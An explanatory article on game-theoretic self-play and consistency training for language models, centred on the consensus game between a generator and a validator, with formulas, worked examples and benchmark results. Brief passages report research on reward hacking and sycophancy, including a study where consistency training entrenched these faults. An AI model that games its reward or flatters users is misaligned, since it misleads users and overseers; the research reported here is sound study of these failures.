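# Self-play between model components for logically consistent predictions

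## Why a model contradicts itself, and what a game between its parts can do

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. A user can get an answer from one in at least two ways, by asking a question and taking the model's output, or by showing the model a candidate answer and asking whether it is correct. The results can conflict. *The Consensus Game* (Jacob, Shen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Barack Obama's birthplace. A model asked where Obama was born may produce "Chicago". Asked about each candidate city separately, the same model may correctly judge that "Honolulu" is right and "Chicago" is wrong.

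Self-play between model components is a family of methods for removing such contradictions. Each method sets up a game between parts of a model, copies of it, or the model and a trained opponent. The rules are designed so that playing well should yield consistent answers. In many of these games, a generator produces answers and a validator judges whether a given answer is correct. The hope is that answers that survive the game are also more often true. If so, such games might help with AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, in cases where nobody can supply the right answers.

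Contradictions of this kind persist in much newer models. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, wrote 350 short logic questions and reworded each in four ways. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly, but got all five versions right for only 86.6% of them. Some gap is inevitable because five questions offer more chances to err than one, and independent errors on 3% of questions would produce about the same figure. But the errors clustered by type of rewording. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini stayed correct on 98.7% of questions reworded into the passive voice, but on only 72.4% of those that turned "if P then Q" into "if not Q then not P". More computation before answering did not raise GPT-5.4's total. It handled stacked negations far better, but began to answer "cannot be determined"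 to questions about "all" and "some" that do have an answer.

### Why ordinary training leaves contradictions in place

Developers shape a model's answers mainly in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning shows the model a prompt $x$ with a target answer $y$ and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that $y$ becomes more probable. Reinforcement learning lets the model produce its own answer $\hat y$, scores it with a reward, and makes high-scoring answers more probable. With $\theta$ for the weights, the two objectives are

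$$\max_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} \log p_\theta(y\mid x) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_\theta \sum_{x} \mathbb{E}_{\hat y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\text{reward}(x,\hat y)\big].$$

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that both sums run over one prompt at a time. A model can produce "Chicago" on one prompt and reject it on another, and no term in either formula compares the two answers. Training removes the contradiction only if the data happen to cover both prompts and move both answers towards the truth. Enough data might remove all such contradictions, but Pres and colleagues argue that developers have nearly run out of easily obtained text and models still contradict themselves.

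Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, studied how the gap between producing and judging answers develops under controlled conditions. They trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tested them during training. The models learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it. The researchers then rewrote every training sentence to carry a different answer. The models switched to producing the new answer, but when asked to judge, they accepted both answers. No training sentence had marked the old one as false. GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 showed traces of the same problem. They were worse at rejecting a wrong song for a given place in the weekly Billboard chart if that song had held the place a week earlier or later.

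The same experiments give a reason to think a game could help. On basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 produced the correct final score half the time. It accepted the true score in 80% of cases and rejected a false one in 88%. Recognising a score is easier than recalling it, so these percentages are not directly comparable. But given two different scores, one of them right, the model would accept only the true one about 70% of the time and only the false one about 2%. The validator uses information that the generator fails to use, and a procedure that made the generator use it would improve accuracy without any new labels. The procedure would not help where both roles lack the same information.

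### Scoring several answers together

The remedy that Pres and colleagues propose is an objective that looks at several prompts at once. They define a consistency function $\phi$ that takes a set of inputs together with the model's outputs on them and returns a higher number when the outputs fit together. Training then tries to raise its expected value:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_1\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x_1),\,\dots,\,y_n\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x_n)}\big[\phi(x_1,\dots,x_n,\,y_1,\dots,y_n)\big].$$

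In the simplest version, $\phi$ depends on a relation $R$ between inputs and a relation $S$ between outputs. It is $-1$ if $R$ holds and $S$ does not, and 0 otherwise.

For a paraphrase, $R$ means "these two prompts ask the same question" and $S$ means "these two answers are equivalent". A model that answers 1912 to one wording and 1915 to the other scores $-1$, and computing this score doesn't require knowing the correct year. For contradictory claims, $R$ means "these two statements contradict each other" and $S$ means "the two verdicts are opposite". In the paper's example, a model has just learned, as a new fact, that Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan, so it should label as false the statement that the Meiji era fell in Japan's feudal period. Two statements can exclude each other and both be false ("it is Monday", "it is Tuesday"), in which case a model that correctly labeled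 both false would wrongly lose a point. The rule works as written when one statement is the exact negation of the other, or when training has already fixed one of them as true.

The scheme is attractive because many failures that researchers treat separately take this form. For example, sycophancy, the tendency to shift an answer towards the user's stated opinion, is a failure to give equivalent answers to prompts that differ only in that opinion. One objection is that the scheme moves the difficulty into the choice of $\phi$. Pres and colleagues reply that checking whether two answers agree is much easier than writing the right answer, and that a language model can do the checking.

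That is convincing for paraphrases but less so for a generator and a validator. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of naming a sudden blockage of blood flow to the heart. A good validator accepts both "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" with near certainty, but a good generator will nearly always produce "heart attack" because people use it more. A $\phi$ that required equal scores from the two roles would penalize a model for favoring the more common term.

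### Three meanings of "consistency"

So far, "consistency" has meant that a model's outputs on related inputs are related as they should be. Papers also use the word for two other properties, and results about one of the three do not carry over to the others.

Sampling agreement is the share of repeated samples on a single question that give the same final answer. It is usually called self-consistency, a name that comes from *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). In that paper, Wang, Wei and colleagues drew 40 chains of reasoning per question from Google's PaLM model and took the most common final answer, which raised accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the vote can succeed even when a single sample is right only 30% of the time, provided that the wrong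 samples are spread across different answers. Sometimes the samples repeat the same wrong answers instead. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), a study of the American law school admission test, GPT-5 scored 97.4% on a 77-question paper both with one sample and with a vote over five, and made the same few errors every time.

A model's probabilities are coherent if they obey the laws of probability. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 to rain tomorrow and 0.6 to no rain. Someone who treats these as fair prices will pay 60 cents for each of two tickets, one worth a dollar if it rains and the other worth a dollar if it doesn't, and will lose 20 cents whatever the weather. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. By the Dutch Book theorem (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Dutch Book Arguments*), one exists whenever the prices break the laws of probability.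 Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use this to measure incoherence. They collect a model's forecasts for related events in stock returns and compute the largest profit a bettor could guarantee against them. The calculation doesn't use the actual returns, so it doesn't measure accuracy. Forecasts can be coherent but inaccurate, as when a forecaster in a wet city gives rain a probability of 0.01 and no rain 0.99 every day.

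*Is This Your Final Answer?* (Wu, Jiang and Aragam, 2026) compares how well several of these properties track the truth across 16 models. The paper's own measure is how far the distribution of answers shifts when an irrelevant sentence is placed before the question, such as a remark about tourists at a castle before a sum about visitors to Buckingham Palace. Each property is judged by how often a correct answer gets a higher score than an incorrect one, where guessing gives 0.5. On simple arithmetic problems, the paper's measure reached 0.917 and sampling agreement 0.861. On high-school statistics, the figures were 0.597 and 0.577, hardly better than guessing. Stability under paraphrase, which is also a consistency across inputs, did slightly worse than sampling agreement on all six benchmarks. Consistency therefore carries some information about correctness, but how much depends heavily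 on the subject and on which inputs are compared.

### Players, payoffs and training

In game theory, a game has players, strategies for each player, and payoffs, which are the numbers the players receive depending on what all of them do. For a language model, a strategy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output, known in reinforcement learning as a policy. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, where no player can gain by changing only its own strategy.

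In a common-interest game, the players do well or badly together, like two drivers who meet on a narrow road. Both keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping right, and the payoffs are the same. In an opposed game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Suppose two people each show a coin, and one wins if the faces match while the other wins if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to choose at random, because an opponent can exploit any predictable pattern. Pres and colleagues note that training a model on $\phi$ by reinforcement learning amounts to a common-interest game in which each prompt is a player. A bettor looking for a Dutch book against a model is playing an opposed game.

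A component is a player in such a game. It may be the same model under a different prompt, a copy of the model, or a separately trained network. The same model is likely to repeat its errors under a different prompt, whereas a separate network may make different ones.

Some methods stop when the game has an outcome. The consensus game of Jacob and colleagues, for instance, re-ranks a list of candidate answers and leaves the weights alone, so the next question needs a new game. Other methods change the weights, so that the model gives consistent answers by itself afterwards. They may fine-tune it on the answers that won, or use agreement or victory as the reward in reinforcement learning, which invites reward hacking: the model finds a way to raise the reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. A third technique, preference training, needs only pairs of answers of which one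 is better. If $s(y)$ is the log-probability that the model gives to answer $y$, a common form of the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(s(y^{+})-s(y^{-})\big),$$

where $y^{+}$ is the better answer, $y^{-}$ the worse, and $\sigma$ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss shrinks as the better answer pulls ahead. Rodriguez and colleagues let the validator decide which answer in a pair is the better one, and so train the generator towards the validator's ranking.

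### Why agreement needs an anchor

A game between a generator and a validator rewards them for agreeing, but its rules don't contain facts such as Obama's birthplace. Jacob and colleagues give an example in which the generator produces "Nairobi" when told to answer correctly and "Honolulu" when told to answer incorrectly, and the validator labels "Nairobi" correct and "Honolulu" incorrect. Both players receive the full payoff and neither can gain by changing alone, so this is an equilibrium even though Obama was born in Honolulu. The players can also agree on uninformative answers, since a model that hedges on every question never contradicts itself. Every method therefore needs an anchor that ties the players to the truth, or at least to their initial predictions.

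The commonest anchor is a penalty on leaving the starting policy. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a new policy $p$ has moved from a starting policy $q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\,\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

It is zero if $p$ and $q$ are the same and large if $p$ gives high probability to outputs that were improbable under $q$. Subtracting a multiple of it from a player's payoff discourages the players from agreeing on far-fetched answers. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, use the same kind of penalty to keep a model close to a fixed reference model while training it to answer consistently across 26 languages.

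The table uses invented numbers for the Obama question to show how the penalty can help. It gives each player's penalty for becoming certain of an answer, excluding the penalty for rejecting the other two.

| Answer | Generator's starting probability | Cost to generator | Validator's starting probability of "correct" | Cost to validator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.20 | 1.61 | 2.12 |
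| Honolulu | 0.35 | 1.05 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 1.16 |
| Nairobi | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.05 | 3.00 | 6.00 |

The generator alone would answer Chicago. Agreeing on Honolulu requires the least change from the two components' starting probabilities, because the validator starts with a probability near 1 for Honolulu and the generator already gave it some weight. But if the validator had started at 0.9 for Chicago and 0.2 for Honolulu, the same calculation would have kept the wrong answer, Chicago.

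Anchoring a model to itself can reinforce faults it already has. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) gave open models one of several faults and then trained them for consistency by various methods. In the runs that trained models on their own selected or revised outputs, reward hacking fell in 63% of cases and sycophancy in only 25%. The sycophantic models agreed with users in much the same way whatever the prompt, so consistency training had little to correct and often made them more sycophantic. The effect was large in base Llama models and almost absent in versions already trained on human feedback, which suggests that this earlier, external anchor helped prevent it.

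Evidence from ordinary commercial models points the same way but is weaker. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) had ten models produce examples and explanations and then judge their own output. The models that agreed with themselves more often also repeated more clinical mistakes from a set confirmed by physicians, even after controlling for accuracy on medical exam questions. This pattern appears across models but not within any single one, so it does not show that making a model more consistent causes mistakes. A model that tends to answer "yes" would also look consistent on many of these tests. Still, choosing among the ten by self-agreement alone would have tended to favor models more prone to these mistakes.

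An anchor can instead come from outside the model, such as labelled answers, a judge, or a program that checks results. Pres and colleagues recommend training for consistency alongside ordinary objectives that reward helpful and specific answers, or adding consistency training afterwards with a limit on drift. Unlike a KL penalty, outside anchors can correct an error that every component shares. But somebody has to supply them, and consistency seemed most attractive as a substitute for questions where nobody can.

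## The consensus game: a generator and a validator settle on one answer

A model may produce "Chicago" as Obama's birthplace and then mark "Chicago" as wrong, but a user needs one answer. One option is to multiply the generator's and validator's probabilities for each candidate answer and pick the candidate with the highest product. Jacob and colleagues object that a model's probabilities are often badly calibrated, meaning they don't match how often the model is right, so their products may be a poor guide to the right answer. Another option is to have the model discuss the conflict in writing, which takes far more computation. The consensus game instead treats the generator and validator as players who must reach agreement, and finds the outcome by simple arithmetic on a few probabilities.

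### The rules

The game starts from a question and a fixed list of candidate answers. Each round has four steps:

1. A fair coin sets a hidden value $v$ to "correct" or "incorrect".
2. The generator sees $v$ and sends one candidate answer, $y$.
3. The validator sees $y$ but not $v$, and guesses $v$.
4. Both players receive 1 point if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Let $\pi_G(y\mid v)$ be the probability that the generator sends $y$ when the hidden value is $v$, and $\pi_V(v\mid y)$ the probability that the validator guesses $v$ on seeing $y$. Each player's expected payoff is

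$$u=\frac12\sum_{v}\sum_{y}\pi_G(y\mid v)\,\pi_V(v\mid y).$$

The same language model plays both roles under different prompts. Replacing "Answer:" with "Incorrect Answer:" in the generator's prompt makes it produce wrong answers on purpose. The game needs these wrong answers because if the generator only ever tried to be right, the validator could guess "correct" every time, whatever the answer was, and both would collect the full payoff. Since a coin flip decides whether the generator should answer correctly or incorrectly, a validator that ignores the answer is right only half the time. The players do well only if the generator gives different answers in the two cases and the validator can tell them apart.

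These rules reward any shared code, true or false, which is why the "Nairobi" equilibrium exists. In another, uninformative equilibrium, the generator sends the same mix of answers whatever the coin shows, and the validator guesses at random. Both then earn half a point on average, and neither can do better by changing strategy alone.

### Tying the players to their starting policies

To favor the true code over the false one, Jacob and colleagues charge each player for moving away from its starting policy, which comes from the language model. The generator's payoff becomes

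$$u_G=\frac12\sum_{v}\sum_{y}\pi_G(y\mid v)\,\pi_V(v\mid y)\;-\;\lambda_G\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_G\,\|\,\pi_G^{(1)}\big),$$

where $\pi_G^{(1)}$ is its starting policy and $\lambda_G$ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty applies separately for each value of $v$. The validator's payoff has the same form, with a penalty for each candidate answer. In all the main experiments both values of $\lambda$ are 0.1.

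The starting policies are normalized versions of the model's probabilities. For the generator, the probability of an answer under the "correct" prompt is divided by the sum of its probabilities under both prompts, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model asked for the correct birthplace gives Chicago 0.60, Honolulu 0.35 and Nairobi 0.05, and asked for an incorrect one gives Chicago 0.60, Honolulu 0.10 and Nairobi 0.30. Chicago is equally probable either way, which suggests that the model produces it because it is a familiar city and not because it is right. After normalization, Honolulu has 0.55, Chicago 0.35 and Nairobi 0.10, so the correct answer, Honolulu, leads before the game begins.

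The validator's normalization compares the candidates with one another. Suppose the validator gives Honolulu a 0.9 probability of being correct, and Chicago and Nairobi 0.8 each, so that it rates all three as probably correct. Normalization divides each "correct" probability by the total for "correct" and each "incorrect" probability by the total for "incorrect", then rescales each candidate's two values to sum to 1. This turns 0.9 into 0.64 and 0.8 into 0.44, so only Honolulu is still rated more likely correct than incorrect.

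Given these payoffs, each player's best reply to the other has a simple form:

$$\pi_G(y\mid v)\;\propto\;\pi_G^{(1)}(y\mid v)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\pi_V(v\mid y)}{2\lambda_G}\right),\qquad
\pi_V(v\mid y)\;\propto\;\pi_V^{(1)}(v\mid y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\pi_G(y\mid v)}{2\lambda_V}\right).$$

An equilibrium is a pair of policies that satisfies both formulas. With $\lambda=0.1$, the exponent is five times the other player's probability, so the generator can multiply or divide the validator's odds on a candidate by at most $e^5$, about 148. A validator that initially gives "correct" a probability of 0.8 can end as low as 0.03, whereas one that starts at 0.999 cannot fall below 0.87.

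The game resembles bargaining in that each player is penalized for moving away from its initial policy and rewarded for agreeing with the other. The more confident player moves less, so confidence acts as bargaining power, whether or not it is justified. Unlike bargainers, the players don't make or reject offers or threaten to walk away, and their rewards are identical apart from their separate penalties.

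### An algorithm from Diplomacy

The method for finding an equilibrium comes from research on Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players form and break alliances. Programs trained to imitate human games predicted human moves well but played weakly. Equilibrium search produced much stronger play, but its moves were ones people rarely make, which is a handicap in a game that depends on cooperation. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, combined the two approaches in an algorithm called piKL-hedge, which subtracts from each player's payoff $\lambda$ times the KL divergence of that player's policy from an imitation policy. In the version of Diplomacy without messages between players, $\lambda=0.1$ gave a program that predicted human moves about as accurately as pure imitation and scored 1.4 times as much against imitation-trained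 opponents. With $\lambda=0.001$, the program beat search without a penalty by about 5% in score and 6% in accuracy.

The team later worked on Cicero, Meta's program for the full game of Diplomacy with negotiation, which placed in the top 10% of human participants over 40 games. According to Quanta Magazine's *Game Theory Can Make AI More Correct and Efficient*, Athul Paul Jacob noticed during that project that the team was building the best possible language model for a game, and wondered about building the best possible game for a language model. The consensus game uses almost the same algorithm, but its anchor is the model's own first answers, whereas the anchor in Diplomacy was a record of what people do and so brought in information from outside.

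In the consensus game, piKL has each player keep a running average of what the other has done so far:

$$Q_G^{(t)}(y\mid v)=\frac{1}{2t}\sum_{\tau=1}^{t}\pi_V^{(\tau)}(v\mid y),\qquad
Q_V^{(t)}(v\mid y)=\frac{1}{2t}\sum_{\tau=1}^{t}\pi_G^{(\tau)}(y\mid v).$$

Both then update at the same time. For the generator the rule is

$$\pi_G^{(t+1)}(y\mid v)\;\propto\;\exp\!\left(\frac{Q_G^{(t)}(y\mid v)+\lambda_G\log\pi_G^{(1)}(y\mid v)}{1/(\eta_G t)+\lambda_G}\right),$$

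and the validator's rule is the same with the roles exchanged. The learning rate $\eta$ is also 0.1. As the number of rounds $t$ grows, the term $1/(\eta t)$ vanishes and the rule turns into the best reply given above. Jacob and colleagues run 5,000 rounds per question. At about 40 microseconds a round, that takes a fifth of a second, and the language model itself has to answer only the initial queries.

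One proven property of the algorithm is that a player's regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. Regret is the gap between the reward the player received and the reward the best fixed policy would have received in hindsight. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) shows that in a two-player zero-sum game, this is enough to bring the players' average policies close to an equilibrium. The consensus game is a common-interest game, where low regret guarantees only a weaker condition, that on average no player would have gained by committing in advance to one fixed alternative. Jacob and colleagues say they have no formal proof that the policies converge, although similar algorithms usually do converge in games where one shared quantity tracks every player's gains.

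A second guarantee keeps each player's average policy within a KL divergence of roughly $1/\lambda$ from its starting policy. With $\lambda=0.1$, this limit is about 10, which is loose enough for a player to become certain of an answer to which it first gave a probability of 1 in 22,000. The bound therefore does very little to keep the players near the truth, and neither guarantee determines which equilibrium they will reach.

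### An example with two candidates

The equilibria are easy to compute when Honolulu and Chicago are the only candidates. Suppose that, after normalization, the generator sends Honolulu with probability 0.4 when the coin shows "correct" and 0.6 when it shows "incorrect". It therefore slightly favors Chicago as the answer. The validator guesses "correct" with probability 0.8 on seeing Honolulu and 0.3 on seeing Chicago. Write $a$ for the generator's probability of sending Honolulu when the value is "correct", and $p$ and $q$ for the validator's probabilities of guessing "correct" on Honolulu and on Chicago. In this example the generator's probability of sending Honolulu when the value is "incorrect" is always $1-a$, and with $\lambda=0.1$ the best replies become

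$$\ln\frac{a}{1-a}=\ln\frac{0.4}{0.6}+5(p-q),$$

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\ln\frac{0.8}{0.2}+5(2a-1),\qquad \ln\frac{q}{1-q}=\ln\frac{0.3}{0.7}-5(2a-1).$$

Three sets of values solve these equations:

| | Generator sends Honolulu for "correct" ($a$) | Validator accepts Honolulu ($p$) | Validator accepts Chicago ($q$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policies | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Agreement on Honolulu | 0.990 | 0.998 | 0.003 |
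| Agreement on Chicago | 0.006 | 0.028 | 0.984 |
| Unstable solution | 0.386 | 0.561 | 0.573 |

The first two solutions are stable, since the players return to them after a small disturbance. So the penalty doesn't rule out the false equilibrium, although it is larger there than at the true one. The divergences for all the choices that the two players face add up to about 2.4 for complete agreement on Honolulu and about 3.8 for complete agreement on Chicago, and the penalty is 0.1 times each total. But once both players have settled on Chicago, a player that went back alone would reduce its penalty a little and lose much more in payoff.

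Which equilibrium the players reach depends on the path their updates take. If they take turns giving their best replies, starting with the validator, they end at Honolulu from any $a$ above the unstable solution of 0.386 and at Chicago from any $a$ below it. The starting value of 0.4 is only just above this threshold. The piKL updates also lead to Honolulu from these starting policies, but by a less precarious path. Because $1/(\eta t)$ is large at first, both players jump to nearly even odds in the second round, and the starting policies then slowly regain their influence.

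If the generator had given Honolulu a starting probability of 0.2 instead of 0.4 (and 0.8 instead of 0.6 for "incorrect"), the same updates would have led to Chicago, even though an equilibrium on Honolulu still exists. Multiplying the generator's and validator's starting probabilities gives the same winner as the updates in both cases. With the original start, Honolulu has $0.4\times0.8=0.32$ and Chicago has $0.6\times0.3=0.18$. With the changed start, Honolulu has $0.2\times0.8=0.16$ and Chicago has $0.8\times0.3=0.24$.

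A heavier penalty can remove the false equilibrium. With $\lambda=0.2$ and the original starting policies, only one equilibrium is left, and in it the generator sends Honolulu with probability 0.86. But if the penalty is too heavy, the players hardly move. With $\lambda=1$, the generator ends with a probability of 0.46 for Honolulu, so it still favors Chicago while the validator favors Honolulu. The right $\lambda$ varies by question because it depends on how far apart the players start and which of them is right.

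### What the game added on LLaMA

Jacob and colleagues tested their method, equilibrium-ranking, on the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Meta's LLaMA, released in early 2023. These models are far weaker than current ones, so the scores are of historical interest, but comparisons between methods still show where the gains come from. The ARC benchmark consists of school science questions, and its "Challenge" set contains the ones that simple search methods get wrong. RACE tests reading comprehension with questions from English exams for middle and high school students. MMLU covers many academic subjects, and HHH has 200 questions about which reply is more helpful, honest or harmless.

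The table gives the percentage of correct answers. "Best simple score" is the highest among four baselines that use no game: the raw generator, the normalized generator, the normalized validator, and the product of the raw probabilities. "Product" multiplies the two normalized starting policies. The game's figures use the validator's final ranking.

| Benchmark and model | Raw generator | Best simple score | Product | Consensus game |
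|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, 7B | 47.3 | 56.5 (generator, normalized) | 58.5 | 58.3 |
| ARC-Challenge, 13B | 51.9 | 59.3 (generator, normalized) | 61.4 | 61.4 |
| RACE-High, 7B | 46.4 | 53.1 (generator, normalized) | 55.9 | 56.4 |
| RACE-High, 13B | 47.9 | 58.9 (generator, normalized) | 62.2 | 62.8 |
| MMLU, 7B | 30.4 | 40.4 (validator) | 35.8 | 39.9 |
| MMLU, 13B | 41.7 | 41.9 (validator) | 43.1 | 45.1 |
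| HHH, 7B | 59.3 | 70.1 (validator) | 69.7 | 71.5 |
| HHH, 13B | 60.2 | 69.2 (validator) | 61.1 | 61.1 |

The consensus game scores 8.5 points higher than the raw generator on average across both parts of ARC and both parts of RACE, at both model sizes. Normalizing the generator accounts for 5.6 of those points, multiplying by the normalized validator adds another 2.5, and the search for an equilibrium adds about 0.4. The paper states that the product consistently does worse than the full method, but the product is slightly ahead on ARC-Challenge at 7B and ties in two other cases. Most of the improvement on these benchmarks therefore comes from asking the model for wrong answers as well as right ones and from combining the generator with the validator, rather than from the equilibrium search.

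That also affects the paper's best-known comparison. On ARC-Challenge, LLaMA-7B with the game scores 58.3, higher than LLaMA-65B at 56.0 and Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM at 53.0. But the two larger models were scored without the game, and LLaMA-7B scores 56.5 with the normalized generator alone. On the easier part of ARC, Meta reported 72.8 for the raw 7B model, above the 71.5 that Jacob and colleagues obtained with the game. Their own run of the raw model gave only 68.2, and they attribute the gap to differences in implementation.

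The search itself matters most on MMLU. At 7B the raw generator scores 30.4, not far above the 25 expected from guessing among four options, and the validator scores 40.4. Multiplying the starting policies gives 35.8. The game recovers most of that loss and scores 39.9, though using the validator alone would have been marginally better. At 13B the game scores 45.1, which is 3.2 points above the best simple score and 2 above the product. The game can therefore protect against a weak generator or validator in a way that multiplication does not, which is useful when nobody knows in advance which of the two is weak.

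The protection failed on HHH at 13B. The validator alone scores 69.2, but after the game both the generator's ranking and the validator's ranking score 61.1, 8 points lower. Setting the generator's penalty to 0.01 and the validator's to 1 raised the score to 70.6. Those settings let the generator move freely and hold the validator in place, so in effect they favor the validator. Knowing that this was the right choice required the correct answers. HHH has only 200 questions, so the game's lead at 7B is about three answers.

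On the two benchmarks with free-form answers, the model first generates its own candidates. TruthfulQA consists of questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions, and answers are scored by whether their wording is closer to a list of true answers than to a list of false ones. With ten sampled candidates, LLaMA-13B scores 33.1 with ordinary decoding, 39.1 with the validator's ranking and 39.8 with the game's generator ranking. The last two scores differ by less than the variation between runs. With the 7B model, no method gains more than about 1.5 points.

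On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the researchers sampled 20 chains of reasoning per problem and compared the game with a majority vote over the final answers. The game's validator ranking scored 15.1 against 14.7 for the vote at 7B, and 23.0 against 22.5 at 13B. The standard deviations are around half a point, so the experiment gives no good evidence that the game helped. *Using ideas from game theory to improve the reliability of language models* (Gordon, 2024) attributes this to the system's inability to generate wrong answers to word problems. If prompting for an incorrect solution doesn't yield a suitably different distribution, the generator's two policies are similar and there is little difference for normalization to use.

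Jacob and colleagues also found that, before the game, the raw generator and the validator chose different answers on 38% to 69% of questions, depending on the benchmark and the model. The gains over the raw generator tended to be larger where disagreement was higher, with a correlation of 0.64 over twelve cases. This fits the idea that resolving contradictions improves accuracy, but it could also arise because a poor generator both disagrees more with the validator and has more room to improve. On MMLU, for example, the 7B generator was barely better than chance, and this case had the most disagreement and the largest relative gain.

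### Later tests and variants

The closest thing to a test of equilibrium-ranking on newer models is in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025), which proposes a rival method. Chen, Zhu and colleagues ran equilibrium-ranking on three models with about 7 billion parameters, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and two from DeepSeek. It scored 77.5% on ARC-Challenge and 59.7% on MMLU, while ranking by the generator alone scored 77.0% and 60.0%. The original gains of around 10 points over the raw generator had disappeared. This is not a clean replication, because each figure is a majority vote over the three models, and voting may already correct some of the errors that the game would have fixed. Still, the validators were weaker than the generators on every benchmark, so the game had less to gain from them than on MMLU with LLaMA-7B.

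Chen and colleagues also object on theoretical grounds that honest judging is not always the validator's best strategy in the consensus game. A validator that would judge an answer wrong can score higher by calling it correct if the generator offers it as correct. Their alternative uses several validators built from different models and rewards each one according to how its verdicts relate to the others'. For each pair of validators, they split a batch of questions in two and make a 2×2 table for each half, counting how often the pair gave each combination of verdicts. The reward is the product of the two tables' determinants, so validators benefit from agreeing only when their verdicts distinguish between answers. If both validators accept every answer, each determinant is zero and they get no reward. If they both accept some answers and both reject others, the reward is positive.

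Under certain assumptions, a validator earns the most from the method by reporting honestly, whatever the others do. One assumption, that validators' errors are independent given the truth, is doubtful for language models, which learn from much the same text and often share misconceptions. Swapping the labels throughout, so that "correct" means "incorrect", also earns just as much as honest reporting. To avoid this, the method relies on validators starting near honest judgments, the same kind of anchor the consensus game uses.

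In the experiments, the validators' majority vote reached 87.0% on ARC-Challenge and 70.7% on MMLU, about 10 points above the baselines. Part of that margin arises because the baselines average in two poor validators. The best single model, judging alone before the game, scored 82.9% and 62.7%, so the gains over it are 4 and 8 points. In the original work, the search for an equilibrium scored at most about 4 points higher than the product of the starting policies.

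Zhang, Zang and Kainz (2024), in *Truth or Deceit?*, prove that the original game has more than one equilibrium. They then study a version in which both players rank all the candidates and score when their rankings match. Any shared ranking is an equilibrium, so $n$ candidates give $n!$ equilibria, or 24 for a question with four options. Like Jacob and colleagues, they rely on the starting policies to lead the players to a good equilibrium. Their main change is that each player responds to the other's most recent policy instead of to the average of all past ones. In an example they plot, this version settles within about 100 rounds, while the consensus game fluctuates for about 3,000 before the players agree.

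The faster version scored slightly higher than the consensus game on most benchmarks, such as ARC-Challenge with LLaMA-7B (59.6% against 58.3%). It scored lower on RACE-High with LLaMA-13B (60.3% against 62.8%). Zhang and colleagues took the consensus game's scores from the original paper, so their results don't show whether those scores can be reproduced.

Other researchers have applied the idea in new settings. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *VLN-Game*, use it in a robot that searches a building for an object described in words, such as a black chair between a television and a desk. The robot collects views of each object that might fit. A model that handles images and text then plays both the generator and the validator, which settle on one object. *VLN-Game* reports that a very small model with the game outperformed larger models without it. *Nash Equilibrium Text* (2026) applies equilibrium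 search to the writing of the answer itself. In one case, a model fills in an answer with 48 slots and can revise any slot until the text reaches an equilibrium. As in the two-candidate example, different starting points lead to different equilibria, and accuracy depends on which one the model reaches. Starting with every slot empty often works well.

Jacob has also experimented with what he calls an ensemble game, in which a large model plays with smaller ones. According to Quanta Magazine, the large model earns one point for matching a small ally's answer and another for differing from a small adversary's. The adversary's answers are examples of what to avoid, like those produced by the "Incorrect Answer:" prompt in the consensus game, but they come from a separate model.

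### A game for every question

Equilibrium-ranking can only choose among the candidates on its list. A multiple-choice list always includes the right answer, but in open-ended use the list consists of samples from the model, and if none of the ten or twenty is right, the players can only agree on a wrong one. Each question is also a separate game, with no payoff linking it to others, so a model could settle on Honolulu as Obama's birthplace and then on "no" when asked whether he was born in Hawaii.

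Because the game also doesn't change the model's weights, the model on its own is still as likely to say "Chicago" as before. An obvious next step, which Gordon mentions and the researchers left for future work, is to feed the game's outputs back into the base model so that its first answer is already the one the two roles would have agreed on.

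## Training a model's answers and its judgments to agree

The simplest way to build agreement into a model's weights is to fine-tune the model on cases where its generator and validator already agree. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues tried this in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (2023), the same year the consensus game appeared. Their paper opens with an example from September 2023, when ChatGPT correctly answered 15 to 7+8 and then labelled "7+8=15" as false.

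In consistency fine-tuning, a model answers an unlabelled question and then, as validator, judges its own answer. Only consistent pairs of answers and judgments become training data, with each output kept under its own prompt. The fine-tuned model then produces a new batch of pairs for another round. If the validator accepted every answer, every pair would pass this filter, so on some tasks the prompt randomly asks for a wrong answer, much as the coin does in the consensus game. On others, the validator chooses between two options in random order.

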